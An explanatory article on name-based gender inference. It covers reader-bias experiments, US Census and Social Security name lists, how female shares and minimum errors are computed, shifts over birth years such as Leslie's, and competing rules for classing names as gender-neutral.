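# Inferring gender from first names: gender-neutral name lists, cultural variation and the limits of classification

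## What a first name tells a reader about gender

Name-based gender inference means guessing from a first name whether a person is a woman or a man. People do it whenever they read about a stranger, and researchers and companies use programs to do it for millions of names at a time. For example, the sentence "Leslie woke up early to walk the dog" has no pronoun and describes a gender-neutral activity, but a reader who has to continue the story will nearly always write "she" or "he".

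A program that looks names up has less information, since it has only the string of letters to match against a table of names and counts. *Jane, John … Leslie?* (Blevins and Mullen, 2015) presents such a program, built for historians and literary scholars. It predicts that a Leslie born in the United States in 1950 is a woman, but with low certainty, because only 52% of the babies given that name that year were girls. Genderize.io, a widely used online service, likewise returns a gender, a proportion and the number of records the proportion is based on.

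Large language models sometimes give no gender. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked two commercial models for the gender of 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71.6%. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous names, so many of these answers were reasonable. A model can also omit gender when it writes about someone. In an example from *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in long texts, a GPT model summarised a message about "My partner (Parker)" without indicating Parker's gender.

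### What readers assume

Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024), in *Biased inferences about gender from names*, measured how people infer a character's gender from a name. In four experiments with English speakers in the United States, they varied whether the character went by first name (Jordan), last name (Smith) or both. The sentence about Leslie adapts one of their openings.

To choose the first names, the researchers had 50 people rate 90 names from 1 (definitely masculine) to 7 (definitely feminine) and kept 21 that spanned the scale. The 21, listed in their analysis file *Norming Data*, range from names such as Matthew and Brian to names such as Mary and Emily, with Quinn, Riley, Jessie and Blair among those in between. Across these 21 names, the ratings correlated at 0.92 with the share of babies given each name who are listed as female in US records, so people know fairly well which names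 are usually given to girls and which to boys.

In the first experiment, 457 people read short openings and finished a sentence about the character, and the researchers counted the pronouns. A "he" does not quite prove that the writer pictured a man, since some people still use "he" for anyone, so the researchers asked about gender directly in the second experiment. Its 1,351 participants read seven two-sentence stories, did some arithmetic as a distraction, and then typed the gender of the person who had, for example, made coffee. The third experiment (1,272 people, sentence completion) and the fourth (1,253 people, recall) repeated the two designs with paragraph-long news stories about someone's accomplishment. Each story named the character four times, starting with the full name.

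The table gives the percentage of answers that made the character a woman, then the percentage that made the character a man. The remaining answers gave no gender.

| Experiment | First name | Full name | Last name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Short text, pronoun | 44 / 49 | 48 / 48 | 8 / 82 |
| 2. Short text, recall | 50 / 49 | 46 / 52 | 13 / 80 |
| 3. News story, pronoun | 33 / 35 | 34 / 36 | 30 / 39 |
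| 4. News story, recall | 47 / 51 | 47 / 49 | 44 / 53 |

When only a surname was given, about four in five answers were male. The gap was much smaller in the last two experiments, where even the last-name group saw the first name once.

The first-name columns look close to even, and the bias toward "he" shows up only when the answers are sorted by how feminine each name is. If readers chose pronouns only by how feminine or masculine the name was, "she" would overtake "he" at the midpoint of the range. In all four experiments it did so later, at names that people had rated somewhat feminine. The two sides of the range also differed in the first experiment. Readers still used "he" for Jackie, which leans feminine, while for Chris, which leans masculine, they wrote sentences with no pronoun more often than sentences with "she".

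The surname effect is large and hard to dispute, but the first-name effect is less certain. In the first experiment, the overall tilt towards men was no longer statistically significant (p = .08) when Gardner and Brown-Schmidt dropped the sentences without a pronoun, which had been counted alongside "he". The tilt remained significant after the same check in the other three experiments. Most of the news stories also described stereotypically male achievements in areas like politics and sport, so readers may have been guessing partly from the achievement. The first-name effect is best read as a modest tilt towards men on top of a fairly accurate sense of how people use names. Readers will therefore take a name that is evenly split in the records to be a man's somewhat more often than a woman's.

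### What the label stands for

The gender a reader guesses from the name Leslie can therefore differ from the sex on Leslie's birth certificate, and Leslie's own gender identity may differ from both. A "gender" column in a dataset can hold the guess, the recorded sex or the person's own identification, and each suits a different question.

Recorded sex is the sex entered on a birth record or in a census. Researchers can use it to count how many of the babies registered as Leslie in 1950 were girls. Self-reported gender is the gender a person gives when asked, and researchers need it to find what share of authors in sociology journals are women. Perceived gender is the gender a reader assumes from the name. Researchers need it to study whether editors who see only the byline treat Leslie's manuscript as a woman's, and Leslie's self-reported gender is not relevant to that question.

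Researchers often confuse gender identity with perceived gender. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, cite a study of computational linguistics papers that used names to study both authorship trends, which concern identity, and citation trends, which concern perception. Whether a study concerns identity or perception also determines what counts as an error. Measuring how often a label differs from people's own gender requires asking them, and Gautam and colleagues add that an error rate from one group does not carry over to another.

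Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 authors of social science articles, including 139 non-binary scholars. A program that chooses between "male" and "female" misclassifies non-binary people every time. US federal birth statistics cannot help identify them because they record no babies as non-binary. Lockhart and colleagues conclude that inference from names suits studies of how outsiders see people, but not studies of self-identity or legal status.

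### Female share and minimum error

A name list is a table of first names with the number of females and males recorded under each. One row of the US Social Security list, which Blevins and Mullen use, reads: Sidney, 1935, 93 female, 974 male. The female share of a name, written p, is the proportion of its bearers whom the list records as female:

p = female count / (female count + male count)

For Sidney in 1935 that is 93 / 1,067, or about 0.087.

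Suppose a program must now label everyone called Leslie, and suppose, as Lockhart and colleagues do for illustration, that 77% of the Leslies in the records are women. If the program labels them all women, it is wrong about the other 23%. If it labels them all men, it is wrong about 77%. The better of the two policies leaves the minimum error:

minimum error = the smaller of p and 1 − p

The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate possible when guessing a person's sex from their first name alone. It ranges from 0, for a name that only one sex bears, to 0.5, for a name split evenly between the sexes.

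A program that knows only the name makes the fewest errors by labeling every Leslie a woman, which mislabels the 23% who are men. Labeling a random 77% of Leslies women and the rest men would get the group's total about right, but it would mislabel 35% of them (0.77 × 0.23 who are women plus 0.23 × 0.77 who are men). Getting the error rate below 23% takes information beyond the name, such as a birth year or a country.

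The 23% who are mislabelled are all men, because every Leslie is labelled a woman. Non-binary people called Leslie are mislabelled too, but the formula does not count them because the records contain only two categories, so the true error is somewhat above the "minimum".

For a group of people, the minimum error is the average of these figures, weighted by the number of people with each name. Pipal and colleagues instead report the maximum possible accuracy, which is 100% minus the minimum error. They chose their sample of 10,000 Chinese names to include many ambiguous ones. Counting each name once, the maximum accuracy was 79.7%, so the minimum error was 20.3%.

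### Whose records, and whose names

The 23% figure comes from one set of records. In *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023) pooled 36 public sources covering more than 150 countries. Their predicted error is 42% for Leslie and 33% for Akira and Kim. Taking birth year into account changes the figure for Leslie further.

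| Records | Female share of Leslie | Minimum error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US births, 1900 (Blevins and Mullen) | 0.08 | 8% |
| US births, 1950 (Blevins and Mullen) | 0.52 | 48% |
| US births, 2000 (Blevins and Mullen) | 0.96 | 4% |
| Illustration (Lockhart and colleagues) | 0.77 | 23% |
| Worldwide collection (Van Buskirk and colleagues) | 0.42 or 0.58 | 42% |

The last row has two possible shares because the minimum error doesn't show which gender is more common. The first and third rows have similar small errors but opposite labels. A program that applied the list for 2000 to people born in 1900 would label nearly every Leslie a woman and be wrong about 92% of them, although its expected error would be 4%. Between those years, American parents went from giving the name mostly to boys to giving it mostly to girls. *The stability of androgynous names* (Seguin, Julien and Zhang, 2021) attributes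 this change to a growing preference for girls' names that end in a long "e" sound.

The reference population is the people whose records make up the name list, and the target population is the people whose gender someone wants to infer. They are almost never the same people, since anyone who had gender records for the target population would not need to infer it.

Their balance of women and men matters even when naming habits are identical. Lockhart and colleagues point to the American Sociological Association, whose members are 56% women overall, but 83% women in its section on sex and gender and 33% in its section on mathematical sociology. Suppose the list in which Leslie has p = 0.77 is half women and half men. Suppose also that women in each section are called Leslie as often as women in the list are, and likewise for men. If w is the proportion of women in the target population, Bayes'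 rule gives the female share among its Leslies, p′:

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × w / (1 − w)

In the sex and gender section, the odds that a Leslie is a woman are 3.35 × 4.88, or about 16.3, so 94% of Leslies there are women and the label "woman" is wrong for 6%. In mathematical sociology, the odds are 3.35 × 0.49, or about 1.65, so only 62% are women and the label is wrong for 38%. The label would change to "man" only in a group with fewer than 23% women.

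A researcher who does not know the share of women in a population has to assume one. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) estimates the gender wage gap among Stockholm taxpayers in 1920 from labels based on first names. Its reference population is 2,000 people, half from the 1880 census of Copenhagen and half from the Swedish census of the same year, and its classifier starts by assuming that a taxpayer is equally likely to be a woman or a man. Both choices are open to question, because the censuses are 40 years older than the tax register and half the taxpayers may not have been women. The choices could be checked in this case because 6,243 of the observations also have a recorded sex.

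### Who infers gender from names

Most users want to answer a question about gender with data that include names but not gender, and they lack the check that the economic historians had. Van Buskirk and colleagues list such studies of juries, homeownership, Alaskan fisheries and the careers of US ambassadors, along with many on publishing and citation in science. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) runs the first names of scientific authors through several inference tools. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) applies the classifier that Van Buskirk and colleagues built to the user names behind about 36 million tweets from 2.9 million people. Companies use similar tools for market research and app development.

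People who test language models for gender bias choose names for the gender they suggest, put them into a prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ChatGPT as a hiring manager, uses sets of male, female and gender-neutral names, with Leslie and Jordan in the neutral set. A name is neutral in this study if the percentages of girls and boys given the name in US records since 1910 differ by no more than 50 points.

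Some scholars think that nobody should infer gender from names. The alternative is to ask people their gender, but at scale this is slow and the data are incomplete. Lockhart and colleagues emailed their survey to 139,882 addresses and sent two reminders, and about 14% of the authors responded.

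## Where lists of names and sexes come from

Researchers who cannot ask people their gender start with a name list, and most lists for the United States come from one of two federal agencies. The Census Bureau counts the people living in the country on a given date, so its lists show how many people of all ages have each name. The Social Security Administration, which runs the public pension system, tallies the names on applications for Social Security cards by year of birth.

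Papers call both of these "census data". *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019), a study of how well software spots names in text, attributes a 139-year history of baby names to the census. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the hiring study, credits the Census Bureau with baby names since 1910. But the Census Bureau publishes no yearly series of baby names. The Social Security files for 1880 to 2018 span exactly 139 years, and both studies almost certainly used them.

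A third source is actual census records. The US government opens individual census forms to the public after 72 years, and IPUMS-USA, a project at the University of Minnesota, distributes samples of the old records. Blevins and Mullen use the samples for 1790 to 1930 in the program described in *Jane, John … Leslie?*. Those samples contain 339,967 different first names, many more than the Social Security files.

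### The Census lists of 1990 and 2020

Before 1990 the Census Bureau did not keep names in its permanent electronic records, according to *Building A Spanish Surname List for the 1990's*. After the 1990 census it attached names to about 7 million records to estimate how many people the count had missed, and the public name lists are a by-product of that work. Word, Coleman and colleagues, in *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, put the sample at 7.2 million records, about 3% of the population. According to Seaver's (2006) summary of the documentation in *1990 Census Data*, about 6.3 million people in the sample gave a name, and the survey over-sampled African Americans and Hispanics. The lists' percentages are probably a little off for the country as a whole as a result.

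One file lists women's first names and another lists men's. Each line has a name, the percentage of that sex who have it, a running total and a rank. In an archived copy of the *names files*, Mary leads the female file with 2.629% and James leads the male file with 3.318%. Mueller and Stumme (2016), in *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter*, counted 5,163 first names, which cover about 90% of the population. Of these, 3,944 are only in the female file, 888 only in the male file and 331 in both.

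The files contain percentages within each sex and no head counts, so a user has to assume a sex ratio to get the female share. If f is a name's percentage on the female file and m its percentage on the male file, and there are as many women as men, then

p = f / (f + m)

A name at 0.03% on the female file and 0.01% on the male file has p = 0.75.

The 331 names on both files are not a list of gender-neutral names. A name is included in a file if at least 0.001% of that sex in the sample had it, which is only about 30 people. A name that 3% of men and 0.001% of women had would be on both files, with a female share of about 0.0003. A name on neither file may still have many bearers, since 0.001% of women in 1990 was about 1,200 nationwide. The U.S. Census Bureau warned on its old *Genealogy* page that such a name is only "reasonably rare".

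The Census Bureau has published first names only once since then, on 14 April 2026, when it released tables of first names by sex, which it announced in *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). Its 2000 and 2010 lists have only surnames. The new list comes from the census itself rather than a follow-up sample, according to the bureau's *First Name Data From the 2020 Census*. The complete file, *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, has 53,615 first names, about ten times as many as the earlier list, and includes only names that occur at least 100 times.

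The bureau's confidentiality safeguards distort the counts, making some negative. The ordinary tables omit the negative counts, while a separate set for researchers keeps them. A handful of men listed under an overwhelmingly female name could therefore be an artefact of the safeguards. The distortion should matter little for common names that are truly mixed, such as Harley, Emerson and Quinn, which are all in the top 1,000 and close to evenly split.

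Women's names are more varied than men's. In *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau reports that 16% of men have one of the ten most common male names, while a little under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female names. It takes nearly three times as many names to cover a quarter of women as a quarter of men. Any list limited to a fixed number of names, or to names held by a minimum number of people, will therefore tend to leave out more women than men.

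### The Social Security birth-name files

The Social Security list grew out of a note by Michael Shackleford, an actuary at the Social Security Administration, on the names of people with Social Security numbers. The agency began compiling the list in 1997. The latest release, announced in *2025's Most Popular Baby Names* (2026), covers births through 2025. According to the agency's *Background information for popular names*, the files draw on every Social Security card application on record as of March 2026 for people born in the United States after 1879.

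In *What's in a Name?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used the files for 1880 to 2018 to train programs that guess gender from a name's spelling. They found 98,400 different names for 351,653,025 babies, and 10,773 of those names (11%) had been given to both girls and boys.

That 11% has the same weakness as the 331 names in the Census lists. The agency does not edit the data, so entries such as "Unknown" and "Baby" remain, and it warns that the sex recorded with a name may be wrong. The files contain 5.2 million boys named James, or about 37,000 a year. If the wrong sex were recorded for one in 5,000 of them, the data would show about seven girls named James every year.

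The Social Security Administration's website shows only the top 1,000 names for each sex. For 2025 these cover 75.6% of boys and 67.3% of girls, according to the agency's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*. Researchers can download nearly all the rest, but the agency protects privacy by withholding names with fewer than five occurrences in the area a file covers.

This small-count rule can change the female share as well as hide rare names, because each sex has its own row in the files. Suppose parents give a name to 20 girls and 4 boys every year for ten years. The national file will show 200 girls and no boys, so p is calculated as 1 when it should be 0.83. A name given to four girls and four boys a year never appears, even though it is evenly split. The rule most affects small communities with distinctive names, including Indigenous ones. It also varies between countries. *A Note on the UK Local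 BMD* (Bush, 2024) reports that the threshold in England and Wales is three, and that the Scottish and Albertan files state no minimum.

### A combined list from four countries

Many programmers use a ready-made file, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gender by Name* (2020), which adds up government counts from four countries:

| Country | Source | Birth years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Social Security files | 1880–2019 |
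| United Kingdom | England and Wales only | 2011–2018 |
| Canada | British Columbia only | 1918–2018 |
| Australia | Attorney-General's Department | 1944–2019 |

The file has 147,270 rows, each with a name, a sex, a count and a probability. A name that both sexes use takes up two rows, so there are fewer names than rows. The probability, which is easy to misread, is the name's share of the aggregate count. A user who wants the female share of a name has to compute it from the counts in its two rows.

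The list is less international than its description suggests, because the United States dominates the totals. England and Wales register about 600,000 births a year, so their eight years of data add roughly 5 million babies to more than 350 million American ones. If a name is mostly male in England and mostly female in America, the combined file will nearly always show it as female. The file also omits birth years, so users cannot restrict it to people of a certain age. It is also missing recent data from its sources. In July 2026, the Office for National Statistics' *Baby names in England and Wales* (2026) added births from 2025.

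### Who is missing

The Census lists include people born abroad who live in the United States, but the Social Security files leave them out. This gap limited *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), a survey of research papers in computational linguistics. The survey used the Social Security files to find 55,133 names that are at least 99% female and 29,873 that are at least 99% male. Only 26,637 of 44,896 papers, or about 60%, had a first author with one of these names. Chinese names written in Latin letters are poor guides to gender, so the method also drops most of them, and the survey's figures for women exclude most Chinese researchers.

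Unlisted names can leave far more people unclassified than ambiguous names do. *The role of gender in scholarly authorship* (2012) matched the top-1,000 lists against 2.8 million authorships in the JSTOR archive of academic journals. It could assign a gender to 73.3% of them, while 24.3% had names not on the lists and 2.4% had names that both sexes used. Some names were missing because the paper used the short lists when longer files exist. But even a long list misses many names in an international population. Hu and colleagues found 21 million different first names among more than 100 million users of Yahoo and AOL, and 72% of those names occurred only once.

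The Social Security Administration removes hyphens and spaces from names, so it counts Julie-Anne, Julie Anne and Julieanne as one entry, and a program that searches its lists for "Julie-Anne" will find nothing. It counts different spellings, such as Caitlin and Katelyn, separately.

All these lists record two sexes. On the 2000 census form, as Word and colleagues describe it, the respondent marked a box for "male" or "female", and one person could fill in the form for everyone at the address. The sex in a census list may therefore be the one a parent or flatmate marked.

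The lists also treat changes of name differently. A birth-name file records the name parents chose, so someone who takes a new first name at 30 generally stays under the old one, while a census list has whatever name was on the form that year. Hu and colleagues found a similar difference between birth records and self-reported data. Among users named John, 97.7% had declared themselves male, compared with practically 100% in the Social Security files. They treat the difference as noise in the user data. Much of it probably is, but the share can't be measured from a birth-name file.

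### Choosing the birth years

The phrase "baby names" is misleading for the early Social Security files. The program dates from 1935, so people born in 1900 applied as adults if they applied at all. In the raw files, only about 30% of the people born in 1900 are male. Blevins and Mullen speculate that women are over-represented because they live longer, so more of them were alive to apply.

As a result, a name that parents gave equally often to girls and boys in 1900 would have a female share of 0.7 in the raw data. Blevins and Mullen's program corrects for this by assuming that equal numbers of girls and boys were born each year. For 1900, it counts each boy's record about 1.67 times (0.5 / 0.3) and each girl's about 0.71 times (0.5 / 0.7). Blevins and Mullen still recommend the old census samples for births before 1930. FlowingData's *The Most Gender-Switched Names in US History* (2019)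 notes that the counts for boys and girls become stable only around 1930.

Researchers seldom know a person's year of birth, but they can often estimate it. To study history dissertations, Blevins and Mullen assumed that authors were between 25 and 45 when they finished, and looked up each name over the 20 years in which the author could have been born. Using a wider range of years makes little difference when a name's sex ratio is stable. Sidney's female share was 0.087 in 1935 and 0.069 across the 1930s, which had nearly ten times as many babies with the name as 1935 alone. The decade figure is arguably better, since the yearly shares range from 0.043 to 0.092.

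Counts pooled over a century or more are misleading when a name has shifted from one sex to the other. The table shows this for Leslie. The yearly counts come from NameCensus' *leslie meaning and history*, and the totals since 1880 come from HowManyOfMe's *How Many People Are Named Leslie?* Both websites republish the Social Security data. The figures for 1880–1974 are the totals minus the later years.

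| Birth years | Girls | Boys | Female share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 4,106 | 680 | 0.86 |
| 1985 | 3,606 | 331 | 0.92 |
| 2000 | 3,623 | 137 | 0.96 |
| 2024 | 495 | 41 | 0.92 |
| 1880–1974 | 139,885 | 102,638 | 0.58 |
| 1975–2024 | 130,144 | 10,320 | 0.93 |
| 1880–2024 | 270,029 | 112,958 | 0.71 |

The pooled female share of 0.71 fits Leslies born in the mid-1950s but misdescribes most of the others. The share was still only 0.52 in 1950. By 1957, when the number of girls peaked at 6,103, it was at least 0.72, because the number of boys never exceeded 2,359 in any year.

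The pooled figure has that value because it weights each year by the name's popularity. According to the decade counts in NameAlmanac's *Le vs Leslie*, 36% of girls named Leslie were born in the 1950s and 1960s. Fewer than 1% were born before 1910, so the decades when Leslie was a boy's name have little effect on the figure.

Pooling births over many years can also make a name look neutral when it isn't. Leslie passes the hiring study's 50-point test only because the study adds up all births since 1910. The gap between girls and boys is 41 points for births since 1880 but 85 points for births since 1975, so about 93% of Leslies under 50 are female. Avery is also on the study's neutral list, but 8,053 girls and 2,098 boys born in 2018 were given the name, a gap of 59 points.

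The 2020 Census list also mixes birth years, but it only covers people who were alive in 2020. Joshua Comenetz, who manages the bureau's names project, calls it "a kind of average of everybody currently living here". It is therefore a reasonable choice for a present-day population of unknown age, but a poor one for people who were writing in the 1920s.

### How names move between the sexes

Leslie went from mostly male to mostly female, as names that switch usually do. Blevins and Mullen note that the reverse is rare and that names that switch also tend to become more popular. Madison was an uncommon boy's name until the mid-1980s and one of the ten most common girls' names by the early 2000s. Blevins and Mullen attribute the pattern to American parents becoming more likely to give girls a fashionable name, and to few parents choosing a name for a son once it is associated with girls. The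 preference for long "e" endings that Seguin, Julien and Zhang proposed for Leslie would not explain Madison.

Counts for the name Leslie suggest that parents can be slow to stop giving a name to boys as it becomes more common for girls. The number of girls named Leslie rose from 1,447 in the 1930s to 14,856 in the 1940s, but the number of boys given the name did not peak until 1952.

Jan went against the usual direction, with the female share falling from 0.82 among people born in 1965 to 0.14 among those born in 1998. Blevins and Mullen suspect that two names share one spelling, an English Jan for women and a Scandinavian Jan for men. If so, the share fell because the mix of families using the spelling changed, and people's ideas of either name need not have changed.

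Bush's work gives a rough idea of how common such switches are. To add genders to 25 million birth records from England and Wales, Bush pooled birth-name files from the United States, England and Wales, Scotland and Alberta. Bush classed a name as simply male or female only if the same sex was in the majority in every year on record. Of 211,627 names, 10,067 (about 5%) did not meet this test and were labelled "mostly male" or "mostly female". Some of these will be rare names whose majority sex changed by chance.

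Names that change sex mostly move from boys to girls, so errors from using the wrong years do not cancel out. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025), which examines conference papers from 1976 to 2010, points out that software based on present-day usage misclassifies many older men named Leslie, Sydney or Kendall as women. It therefore overstates the number of women in the early years of computing. Discarding ambiguous names slightly lowers the estimated number of women. *The role of gender in scholarly authorship* cites work by Lieberson and colleagues (2000) which found that androgynous names in any given era are more likely to belong to women.

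Even with the right birth years, it matters who is in the target population. Misa (2024), in *Women's Participation in Computing*, looked at 475 articles by authors named Leslie in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery. These authors were mostly men in 1970, about half women around 2005, and mostly women by 2020. Babies named Leslie had reached an even split around 1950, some 55 years earlier. The authors' ages explain part of that lag. The shortage of women in computing probably explains the rest, since it lowers the female share among Leslies in the field, as it does in mathematical sociology.

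## Rules that mark a name as gender-neutral

For a given name list and span of birth years, a researcher can calculate the share of people with each name who are female. The researcher must then decide which shares count as gender-neutral. There is no agreed cut-off, so the same name can be gender-neutral in one study and female in another, and the label means little unless the study states its rule.

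### Cut-offs on the female share

The loosest rule in use counts a name as gender-neutral if at least one female and one male on record have it. Hu and colleagues use this rule to describe 10,773 names in the Social Security files as "unisex". According to *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024), Krstovski and colleagues (2023) likewise labelled names that appear for both sexes "gender ambiguous".

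Under the 95% rule, a name is neutral if neither sex makes up at least 95% of the people who have it. *The role of gender in scholarly authorship* applied this rule to the yearly top-1,000 lists and classified 3,809 names as female and 3,070 as male. It assigned a gender to Mary and John but not to Leslie or Sidney. *Men Set Their Own Cites High* (2016), a study of how often scholars cite themselves, used the same method and excluded authors with names such as Jody and Shannon.

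The 95% rule marks considerably fewer names as neutral than the loosest rule does. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) examines emails that staff of the energy company Enron sent between 1998 and 2001. The researchers assumed that the staff were 24 to 67 years old, so they used Social Security births from 1931 to 1977. About 88% of the names belonged to one sex only, which leaves about 12% neutral under the loosest rule. The 95% rule assigned a gender to about 93% of the names and left about 7% neutral.

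You et al., who tested how well language models sort names into female, male and neutral, call a name neutral in a given year if at least 10% of the babies given it were girls and at least 10% were boys. They also call a name female if at least 85% were girls, so a name that is 87% female meets both definitions. If "neutral" takes priority, the 85% cut-off has no effect, because every other name is more than 90% girls or more than 90% boys. If "female" and "male" take priority, only names between 15% and 85% female are neutral.

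You and colleagues label each name year by year, so a single baby can change the label of a rare name. The Social Security files omit counts below five, so a name given to 45 girls and 4 boys appears as entirely female, while a name given to 45 girls and 5 boys is 10% male and counts as neutral. Small counts may be why Morley is female in their data for 2013, neutral in 2015 and female again in 2017. Victory is male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016, which could reflect a real change in use or small counts again.

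Van Buskirk and colleagues base their rule on entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain someone remains about a person's sex after learning the name. For a name with female share p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all bearers have the same sex and 1 when the sexes are evenly split. Van Buskirk and colleagues call a name uninformative if its entropy is above 0.47 bits. At p = 0.9 the formula gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, so the cut-off amounts to requiring a 90% majority. It selects the same names as the 10% rule, except for a few at the boundary.

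Entropy has the advantage that it can be averaged over countries or decades. Suppose half the bearers of a name live in a country where it is 98% female and half in a country where it is 2% female. The pooled female share is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, but the entropy within each country, and therefore the average, is only 0.14 bits. Van Buskirk and colleagues call names like this, such as Andrea and Alexis, conditionally gendered, because knowing the country or the decade removes most of the uncertainty. A name is weakly gendered if its average entropy stays above 0.47 bits both by country and by decade, as it does for Leslie, Kim and Akira.

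Some researchers need a fixed number of neutral names and take them from the top of a ranking. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the hiring study, describes its 25 names as the most gender-neutral in the US records, but they are the 25 with the most babies among the names that pass the 50-point test (25% to 75% female). Leslie, at about 70% female, therefore ranks above any evenly split name with fewer babies. Ranking by balance instead would require a minimum number of births, because a name given to only six girls and six boys would otherwise tie for first.

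### Three names under five rules

Each of these counting rules is a cut-off on the female share, so they are easy to compare on the same names. The 2018 counts for Avery, 8,053 girls and 2,098 boys, give a female share of 79.3% and an entropy of 0.74 bits. The table compares Avery with two invented names, one with 9,990 girls and 10 boys and one that is 93% female.

| Rule | Female share of a neutral name | Avery, 2018 (79.3%) | 9,990 girls, 10 boys (99.9%) | 93% female |
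| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sexes on record | above 0%, below 100% | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| 95% rule | above 5%, below 95% | neutral | female | neutral |
| 10% rule | 10% to 90% | neutral | female | female |
| Entropy above 0.47 bits | about 10% to 90% | neutral (0.74 bits) | female (0.01 bits) | female (0.37 bits) |
| Gap of at most 50 points | 25% to 75% | not neutral | not neutral | not neutral |

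No name gets the same classification from all five rules. Avery's entropy is 0.74 bits, out of a maximum of 1, although about four in five Averys born in 2018 were girls. Entropy stays high even when the split is far from equal, so the minimum error is easier to interpret. A program that labels every Avery born in 2018 female is wrong about 21% of them. The cut-offs can also be expressed as minimum errors. A name that gets a label has a minimum error of at most 5% under the 95% rule, but it can approach 10% under the 10% rule and 25% under the 50-point rule.

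### How clerical errors become neutral names

The Social Security Administration does not edit its name data, so the 10 boys recorded under the invented name may all be errors. One wrong entry per thousand applications would be enough to produce them. Under the loosest rule, they still count as proof that both sexes use the name.

Such errors affect popular names most. If one application in 5,000 has the wrong sex, about seven boys named James would be recorded as girls each year, but a name given to 2,000 boys a year would average only 0.4 such errors. A name needs five to appear in the girls' file, so James would appear there in most years and the less common name almost never would. The loosest rule is therefore likely to mark some of the most familiar male and female names as neutral. A text analysis that uses this rule can then leave names like John and Mary out of its gendered counts.

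Errors in recorded sex can make a common name pass a rule that requires a minimum number of each sex, because the number of errors grows with the number of bearers. Requiring a minimum share avoids this problem. If one in 5,000 boys named James were recorded as a girl, James would be 0.02% female however many boys had the name, far below the 5% that the 95% rule requires to mark a name as gender-neutral.

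Even a minimum share fails if the records are noisy enough. In the self-reported data from Yahoo and AOL, 1.7% to 5.4% of the users with each of the five most common male and five most common female names declared the other gender. The share was highest for Mary, a name with about 900,000 users. At 94.6% female, Mary would be gender-neutral under the 95% rule, although *The role of gender in scholarly authorship* uses it as an example of a name with a clear gender. A cut-off that works for birth records may therefore need to be looser for self-reported data.

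### Counting names and counting people

Under the loosest rule, 11% of the names in the Social Security files are neutral. This is a share of names rather than of people, so a name with ten bearers counts as much as one with five million. The five most common male names and five most common female names account for about 33 million of the 352 million babies, or about 9%. Most names in the files are rare, and most of the neutral ones probably are too.

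A count of people gives a different figure. In *The role of gender in scholarly authorship*, only 2.4% of authorships had a name used by both sexes. (An authorship is one person on one paper, so a prolific author counts many times.) Van Buskirk and colleagues applied the entropy rule to three groups of researchers and found far more:

| Group | Weakly gendered | Conditionally gendered | Total above 0.47 bits |
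| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,778 academic authors | 8.0% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| 10,464 researchers in language processing | 4.8% | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| 7,188 US academics | 4.0% | 5.2% | 9.2% |

These figures are surprising at first, because the entropy rule is stricter than the 95% rule. To count a name as neutral, it requires the less common gender to make up about 10% of the name's records, while the 95% rule requires only a little over 5%, so on the same records the entropy rule would find fewer neutral names.

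Much of the difference comes from the records. Van Buskirk and colleagues used worldwide records, so a name that is female in one country and male in another counts as mixed. The American lists reflect only American usage and omit many foreign names. The reference population can therefore matter more than whether the cut-off is 90% or 95%.

### Lists based on readers and judgement

Counts show how parents have used a name, but an experiment may need names that readers perceive as neutral. Some researchers therefore run a norming study first, in which people rate names. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, tested whether language models use gender-neutral words such as "congressperson" and singular "they". They took their names from *They is Changing*, a study by Camilliere, Izes and colleagues of when English speakers accept singular "they".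 That study had used an earlier norming study to group names as neutral or gendered.

Watson and colleagues drew most of their 20 neutral names at random from this pool, but deliberately included Alex and Taylor because people often use them as examples when discussing gender-neutral language. They used Social Security counts for 1998 to sort the gendered names into female and male, so their lists combine ratings, records and judgement.

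*ProText*, the misgendering benchmark, relies more on judgement. Its names come from Social Security data and online lists of popular baby names, and were sorted by hand with no stated cut-off. The paper acknowledges that the lists may need updating as the use of names changes.

Different methods produce very different lists. *ProText* has 50 neutral names, the hiring study 25 and Watson and colleagues 20, but only Jordan and Casey are on all three. Harper is neutral for Watson and colleagues but feminine in *ProText*. Taylor is neutral in both but female in the hiring study, which chose its female names from the most popular girls' names. If two such studies get different results, the cause could as easily be the names as the models they tested.

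### Why neutral and unlisted names must stay separate

A neutral name appears in the records for both sexes. An unlisted name is missing from the records, so they don't show who uses it. Many analyses drop both kinds of name, which makes the people who have them look like one "unknown" group.

Unlisted and gender-neutral names can differ greatly in frequency. In the JSTOR data, 73.3% of authorships received a gender, 24.3% had unlisted names and 2.4% had neutral names.

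A rough calculation shows how much neutral and unlisted names could each change the result. Women had 21.9% of the authorships with an assigned gender. If all the neutral names belonged to men, the share of women among authorships with listed names would be 21.2%, and if all belonged to women, it would be 24.4%. Assigning all the unlisted names to men or to women instead gives a range from 16.4% to 41.3%. None of these extremes is realistic, but unlisted names are a larger source of uncertainty than neutral names like Leslie.

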